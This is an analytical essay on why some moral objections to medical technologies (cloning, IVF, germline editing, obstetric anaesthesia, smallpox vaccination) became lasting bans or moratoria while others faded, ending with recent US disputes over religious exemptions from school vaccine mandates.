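# Why some moral objections to technologies became lasting bans while others faded, and what this implies for limits on AI

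## What a moral-boundary objection is, and what counts as a lasting ban

Opponents of new medical technologies have often argued that a technique is wrong in itself, whatever good it may do. Critics made this argument against vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth, organ transplantation, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit. Some of these practices are now ordinary medicine, and others are crimes in many countries. Since 2023, campaigners for a pause on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have cited human cloning as a precedent for leaving a technology unused. The strength of that precedent depends on why some prohibitions lasted.

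IVF and cloning are the most puzzling pair. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a womb. To clone an animal, scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and the offspring is a genetic copy of the animal that supplied the cell. Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult. Opponents denounced both techniques as unnatural, and some people opposed both. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists the American bioethicist Leon Kass among the scholars who wanted Congress to intervene over IVF in the 1970s. A quarter of a century later, Kass wrote one of the best-known cases against cloning. He lost the argument over IVF, which won its pioneer Robert Edwards a Nobel Prize in 2010 (Cohen, Daley and Adashi, 2017,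 *Disruptive reproductive technologies*). On cloning, legislators in at least 45 countries had sided with him by 2016.

### Objections about boundaries and objections about harm

A moral-boundary objection is the claim that a practice is wrong because it crosses a line, whatever its consequences. The line may concern nature, God's will, human dignity or the human body. For example, Kass's 1997 essay on cloning, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, calls Dolly the sheep "the work not of nature or nature's God but of man", an objection that does not depend on whether cloned sheep are healthy.

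A risk objection is the claim that a practice should wait or stop because it may cause harm. Evidence of safety could answer it. Cloning drew this kind of objection too. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson 2016) recounts that early signs led people to fear clones would be deformed or age too soon.

One way to tell a moral-boundary objection from an objection about risk is to ask what discovery would change the objector's mind. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan drew much the same contrast between two older disputes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission. Scientists could test the dangers of splicing genes into bacteria, the concern that led them to pause some experiments in 1974, but they could not test the moral standing of a fetus, which he called "a matter of moral belief, often grounded in theology".

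Actual disputes are seldom so easy to classify, and the reason a group gives may not be the reason that moves it. For example, President Clinton gave the commission that had hired Cook-Deegan ninety days to report on cloning, and it concluded that making a child this way was "morally unacceptable". Because its members had trouble agreeing on the ethics, they based the conclusion mainly on the danger to the child's health, which Herzog and Parson found oddly remote from what opponents minded.

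Much the same happened in the dispute over commercial whaling. Scientists repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction. Opponents who objected largely on principle replied by attacking the scientists' methods or saying that catch limits were hard to enforce. No assessment removes all uncertainty, so a person cautious enough to demand certainty will never be satisfied, and Herzog and Parson think such a person may be impossible to tell apart from a principled opponent.

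Coalitions explain much of the mixing of moral objections with worries about harm. People who want a practice stopped on principle are often too few to stop it alone, so they recruit people who worry about harm, and their joint demand includes both sets of reasons. For example, prominent scientists and bioethicists called for a moratorium on gene-edited children in *Nature* in 2019. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, found safety, technical and medical reasons in that call alongside ethical and societal ones. The debate over growing human eggs and sperm in the laboratory also mixes these concerns. Cohen and Adashi (2025), in *Ethical and legal implications of in vitro gametogenesis and germline editing*, list safety alongside embryo destruction and eugenics.

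How long a moral objection lasts does not show whether it was right. Kass conceded that "some of yesterday's repugnances are today calmly accepted", but added that this was not always for the better. A critic writing for Econlib (2009) responded to the concession with a list of things that once disgusted people, including vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and inter-racial marriage. The list is good evidence that disgust alone is an unreliable guide, but it does not refute Kass's qualification, because people can also get used to a wrong.

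### Four things the law can do

A moral objection that reaches a legislature can lead to very different rules. The table shows four of them and what happens to each if legislators do nothing more. This legal default determines which side has to win the next vote. The Dutch and Israeli examples come from *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws around the world.

| Legal outcome | What the rule does | If nobody acts | Example |
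| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Forbids the practice, with no end date | The practice stays illegal | The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002, on creating genetically identical people |
| Moratorium (pause) | Suspends the practice until a date or a stated condition | The suspension lapses on the date, or runs on until someone meets the condition | Israel's 1999 law against human cloning, written to run for five years |
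| Funding bar | Withholds public money and leaves private work legal | The bar stays if it sits in a permanent law and lapses if it sits in a yearly budget | The US Dickey-Wicker Amendment, on research that destroys embryos |
| Regulated permission | Allows the practice under conditions | The practice stays legal within its limits | British embryo research, under licence and for no more than 14 days after fertilisation |

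Some cases fit more than one row. British embryo research is legal, but keeping an embryo past the fourteenth day is an offence. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, many countries have adopted that limit, though interpretations vary, and it is one of the better examples of international agreement in the field.

A practice can also stop when no rule forbids it, because it lacks an approval or funding or because the profession is reluctant. This is usually called a de facto moratorium. The standard case is the long halt in US federal funding for IVF research after the board that had to approve the research ceased to exist.

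A lasting ban is one that is still in force, and largely obeyed, twenty years or more after legislators made it. The twenty-year threshold is a convention, but it is long enough for governments to change several times and for the technique to improve, so a ban's survival reflects more than a delay in repealing it. No law made after December 2006 can qualify yet, however strict it is. Obedience is harder to interpret. A ban may go unbroken because it deters people who would otherwise act, because nobody wants to do what it forbids, or because nobody knows how, and the legal record looks the same in each case.

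### When a moratorium is really a ban

The word "moratorium" originally meant letting a debtor pay late. Cook-Deegan thought people had since stretched its meaning a long way. Some of the suspensions he studied were true pauses, in which work stopped while somebody analysed the problem. In others, he wrote, the word meant "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and people were deliberately disingenuous in using it to suggest a short wait.

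His history of US fetal research shows how a pause can continue indefinitely without anyone voting to make it permanent. In 1985 Congress suspended most federally supported research on living fetuses outside the womb until a congressional bioethics committee had given its views. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. Nobody was left to meet the condition, so the suspension continued until Congress lifted it in 1993.

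The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is a rider, a clause attached to a spending bill, and it expires each year with the bill. By 2016 Congress had renewed it in every health budget for two decades. Cook-Deegan had noted earlier that such clauses were temporary because of how US budgets work, but that their authors intended a permanent bar on federal money, knowing that private laboratories would carry on. Spivak and colleagues call these riders "sticky". A rule that lapses by default can still last, as long as no majority forms against renewing it.

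According to *Germline genome editing*, a paper on whether an international moratorium could work, a moratorium needs either a fixed term or a stated event that will end it, and the idea of an open-ended one "cannot hold". By that standard, several famous moratoria were mislabelled. The 1985 case suggests also checking whether the person or body able to end the pause exists and has a budget.

Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), who want fewer restrictions, argue in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* that policymakers around the world have often overreacted to new reproductive science with hasty bans and pauses instead of public dialogue or time-limited oversight. Their criticism is strongest when a pause is justified by safety but its real reason is moral, because scientists may then spend years meeting a safety condition that would never have been enough to end the pause.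 It is weaker against an open moral-boundary objection. Someone who holds that a practice is wrong in itself will think the law should halt it with no end date, and the halt is dishonest only if it is called a pause.

Provisional rules have the practical advantage of being easy to correct. In 1997 Cook-Deegan compared three ways of refusing changes to the germline, the eggs, sperm and early embryos through which DNA passes to later generations. German law made such changes a crime. Britain had a licensing authority that was not allowed to license them. In the United States, a federal advisory committee said that it would "not at present entertain proposals". This wording let the committee change its position by announcement, whereas the German parliament would have had to amend a criminal statute.

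### What ends a pause

Herzog and Parson, both legal scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied moratoria because people were proposing one on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate. They found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two moratoria, and assembled twelve. Seven came from diplomacy, including those on nuclear testing, commercial whaling and territorial claims in Antarctica. Five came from biomedical science and its uses, including those on fetal research, cloning and genetically modified crops. Herzog and Parson counted only suspensions that took effect and that at least some backers meant to be temporary. The set therefore leaves out measures that were bans from the beginning, and it cannot be used to estimate how often proposed moratoria never start. They sorted the twelve by purpose.

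A *risk-management* moratorium gives people time to study an activity whose harms may be serious and are poorly understood. It ends when they know enough to resume under controls or to decide against resuming, so it must allow the research needed to make that decision. Practitioners often support such a pause, partly out of real concern and partly to prevent stricter rules from outside. The gene-splicing pause is a clear example. A later pause, on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, went badly at first. Outsiders judged the resulting controls so lenient that opposition grew, and US funding agencies imposed a broader halt.

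A *principled-conflict* moratorium is a partial victory for people who judge a practice wrong in itself. Safety findings cannot settle such a dispute, so these pauses end through politics or when the facts that made the practice attractive change. Opponents of dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea won over enough governments to turn a pause into a full prohibition. The dispute over genetically modified crops in Europe was only partly about principle, and both sides may have worn each other out. Research can also make the disputed practice less necessary, as it did when scientists found sources of stem cells that did not require embryos. Herzog and Parson count only fetal research as a pure case, because its opponents did not appeal to uncertain risks. They conjecture that practitioners never support a principled-conflict moratorium.

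A *bargaining* moratorium stops tempting acts that would wreck a negotiation, and only the parties to the negotiation adopt it. It should end with an agreement, but it can also continue after an agreement is no longer needed. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica when the claims were frozen, and the freeze became the basis for governing the continent. In 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a halt on tests, although no comprehensive test-ban treaty was in force.

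Five of the twelve cases, including cloning, fit no single type. Herzog and Parson suspected that cloning's position was unstable. The official reason for the US funding halt was the danger to clones, so research that reduced the danger would remove that reason without weakening the moral objection.

### Six technologies and a larger number of practices

Vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth, transplantation, IVF, cloning and germline editing make a useful comparison because each met a moral-boundary objection but their legal outcomes differ. All six belong to medicine, so doctors, patients and health authorities appear in every case, which makes the differences easier to trace. But patients who want a treatment are a powerful lobby that many other technologies lack. The selection also favours objections loud enough for historians to notice, since a technique that scientists quietly dropped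 on moral grounds would leave little record. Six is also a small number of cases from which to infer causes.

More bans count as lasting if we count by practice rather than by technology, and the law usually regulates practices. "Cloning" covers copying a sheep, making a cloned embryo for research and making a cloned child. The Dutch Act of 2002 banned creating identical people and creating embryos for research, but provided in advance for the repeal of only the research ban. Transplantation likewise includes taking organs from the dead, taking them from living volunteers and paying for them.

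Germline modification also needs to be divided into separate techniques. In 1995 researchers proposed a way to help women with faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own that pass from mother to child. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Cook-Deegan thought this was very likely a crime under German law, though he could not identify anyone the law would be protecting. Britain later approved the technique for patients. Before then, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, British law had allowed changes to the genetic makeup of eggs, sperm and embryos only in the laboratory. A survey that treated germline modification as a single technology would be wrong whether it listed Britain as forbidding it or allowing it.

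## Anaesthesia in childbirth: an objection that faded within about fifteen years

Some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth held that God had ordained the pain of labour and that doctors had no right to remove it. This moral-boundary objection mattered for a much shorter time than the medical objections.

In 1846 American surgeons began using ether, an inhaled vapour that makes patients unable to feel pain. On 19 January 1847 James Young Simpson, professor of midwifery at the University of Edinburgh, gave it to a woman in labour. Nobody knew whether ether would stop contractions as well as pain. Simpson picked a patient whose deformed pelvis meant that he would have to turn and extract the child himself, so the birth could go ahead even if the contractions stopped. Her contractions continued. Within four months doctors in Paris, London, Jena and Boston had tried ether in deliveries.

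Ether was bulky to carry, and doctors needed a lot of it. Simpson first used chloroform in labour on 8 November 1847, and many doctors who had refused ether accepted chloroform. In December he published a pamphlet answering the religious objections, and he reprinted it with his other papers in *Anaesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, Etc* (1849). In April 1853 Queen Victoria took chloroform for the birth of her eighth child.

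### What the objectors argued

The religious objection rested on Genesis 3:16, where God tells Eve after the fall, "in sorrow thou shalt bring forth children". One clergyman called chloroform "a decoy of Satan" that would harden society and "rob God of the deep earnest cries" of people in trouble. He thought suffering turned people towards God, so removing it would be a loss even if the birth went well.

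Simpson's best reply was that his opponents were inconsistent. In the same passage, God condemns Adam to earn his bread by the sweat of his face, and to die. Yet nobody thought it sinful for a farmer to use a horse or a steam engine, or for a doctor to keep a patient alive. Simpson's medical opponents also eased labour with warm baths and pressure on the back, and he asked why it was lawful to relieve some of the pain but sinful to relieve all of it.

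His other replies were weaker. He argued that the Hebrew word translated as "sorrow" meant muscular effort, because the Bible uses different words for the pangs of labour, and that anaesthesia left this effort intact. But the lexicon he relied on also gave "to toil with pain" as a meaning of the root. He also argued that no human device could have removed the pain if God had wanted it to be permanent, but that reasoning would justify anything people are able to do.

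Some objectors appealed to nature or providence without citing the verse. A teacher of midwifery in Dublin wrote to Simpson that feeling there was strong against using ether "merely to avert the ordinary amount of pain" that the Almighty had allotted to labour. Simpson replied in *On the Use of Anæsthetics in Midwifery* (1849) by rewriting the sentence as an objection to using carriages to avoid the ordinary fatigue of walking.

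Simpson wrote that article in reply to Charles Meigs, professor of midwifery in Philadelphia and one of the most respected opponents of the practice. Meigs thought the pain was useful. He called a labour pain a "salutary and conservative manifestation of life-force", and said the patient's answer to "Does it hurt you?" was his best guide when he applied forceps. Simpson replied that an operator ought to know the anatomy, and that Meigs's textbook did not mention this rule.

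Simpson cited records from a Dublin maternity hospital to counter the idea that pain protected the mother. One mother in 320 died after labours of up to two hours, and one in six after labours of more than thirty-six hours. These figures make it hard to believe that prolonged pain is good for the patient. Simpson also believed that pain kills, but the figures do not show this, because an obstructed birth is both longer and more dangerous.

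Other doctors objected on grounds of decency. William Tyler Smith, a London lecturer on obstetrics, predicted that ether and chloroform would soon be expelled from the delivery room because they made women talk obscenely, according to an 1849 review of his textbook, *Parturition and the Principles and Practice of Obstetrics*. Simpson replied that he had never seen this in a patient, and neither had the colleagues he asked. An American reviewer of Simpson's book, *Anæsthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform in Surgery and Midwifery*, thought any indecency was the doctor's.

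Meigs's objection about safety was the hardest to answer. He wrote that if he gave the drug to a thousand women merely to prevent a natural pain, and killed one of them, he would wear sackcloth and ashes for the rest of his life. Simpson compared the drug to railways, which sometimes kill passengers. Nobody concludes from those deaths that everyone should walk from Philadelphia to New York, he argued, and he suspected that walking would kill more people.

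The comparison only works if the pain of labour is a harm worth some risk to avoid. Meigs denied this for ordinary births, though in March 1849 he wrote that he might use an anaesthetic if he had to turn a child in a very difficult delivery. He objected to the risk, but his objection depended on a moral judgement about pain. Because he saw almost no benefit in painless labour, he would have accepted only a risk close to zero.

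Simpson could not show that the risk was so low. By 1848 he had delivered about 150 women under anaesthesia. Two had died of puerperal fever, an infection after childbirth, which he blamed on an epidemic then killing mothers across Edinburgh. Even without those deaths, 150 births would have been far too few to rule out a risk of one in a thousand. Critics also had too few cases. In the debate printed as *Midwifery: An Account of Seventeen Cases of Parturition*, a London doctor presented seventeen labours that he said chloroform had harmed, and a colleague objected that seventeen were too few to settle the matter.

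### Was the religious opposition real?

Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, concluded that opponents mainly wanted to keep pain because they thought it necessary for survival or helpful in diagnosis. Biographers and historians had described a wave of religious hostility that Simpson had to overcome, but Farr called the religious opposition "no more than a myth of historiography". On this account, Simpson prepared a defence against religious objections that never came, and historians took his defence as proof that they had.

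Simpson's own book contains a good deal of evidence for this view. Thomas Chalmers, a leading Scottish churchman, at first could not see that ether raised any theological question. When a friend explained the Genesis argument, Chalmers advised ignoring the "small theologians" who made it. Simpson received letters of approval from Presbyterian, Independent and Episcopalian clergy, and by July 1848 he no longer met religious objections in Edinburgh. The American reviewer was surprised that Simpson had given the subject a long chapter.

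The famous "decoy of Satan" remark is also weaker evidence than its repetition suggests, because it comes from one clergyman's private letter to a medical friend. Simpson copied the words into a letter to Protheroe Smith, a London obstetrician, and they reached other pamphlets through Smith.

Even so, some people did make the religious objection. In July 1847, five months before Simpson's pamphlet, an article in an Edinburgh medical journal accused doctors who gave ether in labour of forgetting that God had ordered women to bring forth in sorrow. The same passage called pain "the mother's safety", so it used scripture to reinforce a medical argument.

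The best evidence of religious scruples among patients comes from Liverpool. The surgeon W. H. Bainbrigge wrote in *Remarks on Chloroform in Alleviating Human Suffering* (1848) that he met objections "almost daily", chiefly from women and on religious grounds. Some of his colleagues agreed with these women, but most hesitant doctors feared that chloroform was dangerous. Bainbrigge was not a neutral witness, since he was campaigning for the drug and borrowed Simpson's arguments from the Hebrew Bible. But he addressed his pamphlet to the women of Liverpool and spent much of it on scripture, which would have been odd if few of them had scruples. Patients who quietly refused chloroform would also have left little trace in the medical journals, where historians have looked for religious opposition.

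If religious scruples were keeping women from using anaesthesia and Simpson's pamphlet removed those scruples, anaesthesia should have become more common after the pamphlet appeared in December 1847. The Edinburgh maternity hospital's case-book does show a marked and statistically significant increase between the 11 months before the pamphlet and the 11 months after it (P below 0.01).

A bigger problem for this result than chance is that chloroform had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet. It was so much easier to use than ether that it could have produced the whole increase. Two of the hospital's house surgeons, whose report Simpson printed, wrote that anaesthesia became general there "shortly after the discovery of chloroform". A count of anaesthetics also can't show why the other women went without. A better test would need a hospital where chloroform arrived long before the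 pamphlet, or a record of the reasons patients gave for refusing.

The sources suggest that some women and doctors had sincere religious scruples in 1847 and 1848, but that no organised religious movement backed them. Farr was right to reject the story of a battle between medicine and the churches, but went too far in calling the opposition a myth.

### How doctors changed their minds

The medical dispute lasted longer, and its outcome depended on technique as well as argument. Simpson poured chloroform on a handkerchief, judged the dose by its effects and usually kept the patient unconscious until the birth. John Snow, a London physician now better known for his work on cholera, thought this method dangerously imprecise. He built a brass vaporiser and stood it in water to keep the temperature steady, which gave him better control over how much chloroform the patient inhaled.

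Snow also gave women in labour less of the drug. He waited until the second stage, when the mother begins to push, and aimed to dull the pain without putting her fully to sleep. Many of his patients could still push when asked. He found that light doses had little effect on the contractions, while deep ones could relax the womb. His surviving casebooks describe giving chloroform to 77 women in childbirth.

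Some opponents of the practice gained this experience themselves. Francis Ramsbotham and Tyler Smith, who had both written well-known obstetric textbooks, worked alongside Snow and changed their minds. Ramsbotham, who had expected disaster, admitted that casualties had been "astonishingly few". The Queen's three physicians had also been doubtful. They consulted Simpson in 1848 and Snow in 1849, yet the Queen had no anaesthetic when she gave birth in 1850. Over the next three years they worked with Snow on other patients, and in 1853 they called him in for her delivery.

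That sequence suggests that the Queen's doctors had changed their minds about chloroform before she took it, although no document records why they agreed. The royal birth still appears to have increased demand. Women in labour made up 2 of Snow's 462 patients in the 52 weeks before it and 16 of 487 in the 52 weeks after it. The later patients included three relatives of an archbishop, which would be surprising if the church had condemned the practice.

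The result is much weaker over the whole of Snow's casebooks, where childbirth accounted for 1.8 per cent of cases before the Queen's delivery and 2.3 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The two calculations differ because Snow had attended more births in the late 1840s and the year before the royal delivery was a low point, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery. These figures all come from one fashionable practice, and few newspapers mentioned the Queen's anaesthetic, so the figures show little about the wider public.

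Doctors certainly heard about Queen Victoria's use of chloroform. The *Association Medical Journal* predicted that her example would remove much of the "lingering professional and popular prejudice", in a passage reprinted in *Chloroform in Labor Sanctioned by Royal Example* (1853). Thomas Wakley, the editor of *The Lancet*, questioned whether the report was true and attacked the royal physicians for even considering chloroform.

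### Slow spread without a ban

Farr put the length of the opposition at less than fifteen years, but that covers only the argument. Pain relief in childbirth took longer to become common. Simpson wrote in 1848 that doctors like him in Edinburgh already rarely delivered a baby without chloroform. Elsewhere most women gave birth without a physician or a hospital, so a change in medical opinion did not affect them. Graham complained in *Chloroformization in Midwifery* (1857) that many people still regarded the practice with distrust and even horror. Dodson found in *Obstetric Anæsthesia* (1888) that using anaesthesia in labour was still "clearly the exception rather than the rule". Meigs caused some of the delay in the United States, where his lectures and textbooks had made the subject taboo, according to *The Miracle of Anæsthesia*, a medical graduate's thesis.

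There is no sign that any government, church or medical college banned anaesthesia in childbirth. Simpson collected denunciations from lecturers, medical societies and journals, and had every reason to complain of a formal ban, but he reported none. He did write that a Scottish minister had refused communion to members of his congregation who used a machine to blow the chaff from their corn, on the grounds that only God should raise a wind. He reported no similar punishment for using chloroform, but he described a clergyman who stopped him in the street to say that he had just reassured a patient who felt she had sinned by taking it.

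The law also did not force chloroform on anyone, as it later forced vaccination on many families, so a woman with religious scruples could decline it. A woman who wanted chloroform needed her doctor's consent, and Meigs acknowledged refusing several patients who asked him for it during labour.

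## Vaccination: objections that won exemptions but no ban

English parents could refuse chloroform, but from 1853 they could not lawfully refuse to have a baby vaccinated against smallpox. Compulsion turned scattered dislike of vaccination into a mass movement, which won parents a legal way to opt out in 1898 but never won a ban. In 1840, Parliament had banned inoculation, an older procedure that vaccination had largely replaced.

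### Sermons against inoculation

To inoculate someone, a doctor took matter from a smallpox sore and put it into a cut in a healthy person's skin. The person usually had a mild case and was immune afterwards. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of a British ambassador, came across the practice in Constantinople and had her daughter inoculated in London in 1721. The Boston minister Cotton Mather had heard of it from Onesimus, an enslaved African man in his household. During an epidemic that same year, Mather persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to try it.

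The clergyman Edmund Massey attacked inoculation in a London sermon in July 1722. His text was the story of Job, whom Satan covers in boils, and he suggested that the devil had done this by something like inoculation. Massey argued that God sends disease to test people's faith or punish their sins, so anyone who deliberately infects someone usurps God's authority. This objection did not depend on how many inoculated people survived.

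In Boston, several leading ministers supported inoculation and most of the town's doctors opposed it, so the dispute does not fit a story of clergy against doctors. In November 1721 somebody threw a bomb into Mather's house. Boylston kept count of his inoculated patients, and about one in forty died, compared with about one in seven of the Bostonians who caught smallpox in the ordinary way. The two groups may have differed in age and health, but such differences seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

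Those figures could not settle another worry, that an inoculated person could give full-strength smallpox to the neighbours. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris, a law court with powers over public order, suspended inoculation in the city during an epidemic that many people blamed on the practice. The court asked the university's faculties of medicine and theology for their opinions. In 1774, after Louis XV died of smallpox, royal doctors inoculated his successor.

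### Cowpox, and the ban on the older method

In 1798 Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, reported that cowpox, a mild infection that people caught from cattle, protected them against smallpox. He had deliberately infected patients with it, a procedure that became known as vaccination, from the Latin for cow. Vaccination could not start a smallpox outbreak, but many people were disgusted by the idea of putting cow matter into a child. Beck (1960), in *Issues in the Anti-Vaccination Movement in England*, mentions clergymen who warned mothers that their children would grow cows' faces and horns. Others objected that vaccination was unnatural.

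Beck thought objections of this kind could not have produced a movement, and the dates support her. The sermons about horns came soon after Jenner's report, but organised campaigning began only in the 1860s. One kind of disgust lasted longer. Some educated Victorians, for religious reasons, preferred drains and clean streets to immunisation because they thought vaccination polluted the blood.

Vaccination and inoculation competed for about a quarter of a century. Some doctors still credited inoculation with the decline of smallpox, and the London Inoculation Hospital kept inoculating its in-patients until 1821. In 1840 Parliament paid for free vaccination of the poor and outlawed inoculation, making it punishable by up to a month in prison. It repeated the ban when it rewrote the law in 1867.

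Massey's side got the ban it had wanted, more than a century late and for a different reason. Parliament banned inoculation because it spread smallpox and a safer method existed, and the ban's supporters did not object to interfering with providence. Almost nobody lost anything, since parents could still get their children protected for free. The safer method alone may not explain the ban, because inoculation also endangered other people, and one case cannot separate the two causes.

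### Compulsion and the movement against it

*The Politics of Prevention* (Porter and Porter, 1988) describes compulsory vaccination as one of the first effective uses of state power over traditional liberties in the name of public health. Parliament tightened the law twice and then loosened it in stages.

| Year | Change in the law | What a refusing parent faced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1853 | Infants must have the vaccine within three months of birth | A single fine or prison term |
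| 1867 | Compulsion covers children under fourteen | Repeated and rising penalties until the parent gave way |
| 1871 | Every local authority must appoint a vaccination officer | The same penalties, with a greater chance of prosecution |
| 1898 | Parents may claim a conscientious objection | No penalty if a magistrate accepted the claim |
| 1907 | A formal declaration is enough | No penalty once the parent had made the declaration |
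| 1946 | The National Health Service Act ends compulsion, with effect from 1948 | Nothing |

People objected to compulsion on grounds of liberty before vaccination became compulsory. In 1808 George Canning, a future prime minister, told Parliament that he believed vaccination was a safe protection against smallpox but would oppose any measure to compel it. He objected to the state making a decision that belonged to a father, and did not argue that vaccination was risky or morally wrong in itself. Anyone who holds that view consistently cannot support a ban on vaccination, because a ban would also take the decision away from the family.

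Other opponents did think the procedure harmful, and they had some evidence. Vaccinators usually took fluid from one child's blister to vaccinate the next. In 1871 the surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson told a parliamentary committee about two sets of cases in which this had passed on syphilis. Fluid taken from calves removed that danger but did not become standard until the 1890s. For two decades, the state therefore compelled parents to accept a risk that it could have reduced.

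The opponents agreed on little except repealing compulsory vaccination. Charles Creighton, a historian of epidemics, believed that smallpox came from the vapours of rotting matter and that vaccination could therefore only poison the blood. Edgar Crookshank, a professor of bacteriology, accepted that each disease had a specific cause but still rejected Jenner's method. Working-class campaigners in the north had little patience with southern intellectuals who recommended spiritualism and natural healing. All these opponents could support ending compulsion, but to demand a ban they would have had to agree on what was wrong with vaccination.

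Repeated prosecution gave them a common grievance. In Keighley, Yorkshire, members of the local board went to prison for refusing to prosecute parents. In March 1885 an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 people marched in Leicester and hanged Jenner in effigy. Peter Taylor, an MP who, according to Beck, had sponsored the compulsory clauses of 1871, told Parliament in 1883 that compulsion was "the most absolute invasion of the sacred right of the parent".

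The best reply came from the scientist and MP Lyon Playfair, who argued that vaccination protects other people as well as the child, so one person's disbelief in it could not justify an exemption that harmed society. He called the death of an unvaccinated child "omissional infanticide". Beck notes that ratepayers who did not want to pay for a new sewer, by contrast, never pleaded that they did not "believe" in sewers. She suggests this was because everyone could smell the improvement and because sewers did not interfere with anyone's body.

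### The conscience clause

A Royal Commission spent seven years on the dispute and reported in 1896. The majority found that vaccination worked and wanted to keep it compulsory, with gentler enforcement. Two members, William Collins and the Leicester MP James Picton, refused to sign. They wanted compulsion to end but would accept a conscience clause in the meantime.

Some of the firmest defenders of vaccination also came to support the conscience clause. Francis Bond, a Gloucestershire health officer, founded the Jenner Society in 1896 to fight the anti-vaccination campaign in print. He concluded that prosecutions were making martyrs for his opponents, and reasoned that if sincere objectors could claim an exemption, magistrates could still punish parents who had simply not bothered to vaccinate their children.

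Under the Act of 1898, parents had to convince a magistrate that they sincerely disbelieved in vaccination and objected to putting infectious material into their child's blood. *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907* (Durbach, 2002) reports that officials had issued more than 200,000 exemption certificates by the end of 1898. In 1899, objectors' children made up only 3.5 per cent of births. Most of the early certificates were presumably for older children whose parents were already in dispute with the authorities.

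Magistrates could be hostile, and most applicants were working-class parents, many of them mothers, whose capacity to have a conscience at all was publicly disputed. In 1907 Parliament removed the magistrates' power to judge them. Certificates rose from 57,675 in 1907 to 162,799 in 1908 and 190,689 in 1909, and the exemption rate grew to a quarter of all births. The number of parents with a conscientious objection probably did not nearly triple in a year. More plausibly, many had objected only mildly or could not face a magistrate, so the figures reflect how hard it was to refuse as much as how many parents objected.

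The campaigners claimed a victory in 1898, and the historian Roy MacLeod agreed. Porter and Porter are more cautious. Smallpox was much rarer by then, partly because of vaccination. On their account, this helped to weaken the case for compulsion, and Parliament could make the concession at less risk than in 1871.

The exemption became easier to get in 1907, and in 1946 Parliament abandoned compulsion altogether. Throughout, any family that wanted vaccination could have it. The objectors had won the right to opt out, which was most of what they had asked for in the case of parents whose complaint concerned their own child's body.

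### Cell lines from aborted fetuses

Catholic authorities have not banned vaccination either. A story that Pope Leo XII forbade it in the 1820s still circulates, but nobody has produced the decree. The modern Catholic dispute concerns how some vaccines are made. In the 1960s scientists grew cells from the lung tissue of two aborted fetuses, and manufacturers still use descendants of those cells to grow the viruses for some vaccines, including those against rubella and chickenpox. This requires no new fetal tissue, but people who regard abortion as a grave wrong ask whether accepting these vaccines makes them complicit in it.

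The Vatican's doctrinal office, then called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, addressed this in its December 2020 *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines*. The note holds that abortion is wrong, but distinguishes the people who carried out the abortion from a patient decades later who neither wanted nor caused it and cannot undo it. It considers the patient's connection to the wrong remote, and the duty to avoid even a remote connection gives way when a dangerous disease is spreading and no vaccine free of the link is available. It concludes that using such a vaccine does not imply approval of abortion.

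The note also asks manufacturers and governments to provide vaccines that raise no such problem. It holds that vaccination should as a rule be voluntary, and that people who refuse for reasons of conscience must take other precautions against infecting others. The Church thus permitted the vaccines while keeping its moral objection to abortion. Both sides of a dispute over mandates can quote the note, since it accepts the vaccines but says vaccination should normally be voluntary.

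### American mandates in December 2026

James Childs, a father in Maine, took the cell-line objection to the US Supreme Court. His son was due to start eighth grade at a public school, but Maine no longer allows religious exemptions, which its legislature voted to repeal in 2019. Childs objected to two of the required shots, sued, and asked the Court for an emergency order exempting his son during the case.

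On 3 December 2026 the Court refused that request in a brief unsigned order. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the exemption for the boy. The Court did not decide whether Maine's law violates the Constitution, and the lawsuit continues. KTBB's *Supreme Court rejects emergency appeal for religious exemption* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the appeal as turned back "for now".

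According to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026), Childs accepted Maine's power to require vaccines but argued that a state that excuses some children on medical grounds must also excuse others on religious grounds. Defenders of such laws reply that a medical exemption serves the law's purpose of protecting children's health, and a religious one does not. NPR also reports that Childs offered no evidence for his claim about cell lines. That is too dismissive, because the historical link exists and the disagreement is over whether it matters morally.

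The Court had denied similar requests from California in October 2025 and from a Catholic mother in New York in September 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026), the justices were due to decide within weeks whether to hear a challenge by Amish schools to New York's rules. Until they take such a case, the governing precedent is a 1922 ruling that lets states require vaccination for school even when there is no outbreak.

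West Virginia is another of the five states with no religious exemption in force. Governor Patrick Morrisey issued an order to create one, but the order was on hold in July 2026 (Fields, 2026, *West Virginia school vaccine requirements remain in effect as legal challenge continues*). In October the state's highest court combined two cases about the exemption (Douglas, 2026, *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court*).

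Florida's leaders went further and tried to repeal the mandates. In September 2025 the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, compared them to slavery, and he has argued that "your body is a gift from God". The campaign stalled in the legislature. In April 2026 Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state House, refused to bring the issue to the floor, citing vaccines "that have been working for decades" (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*).

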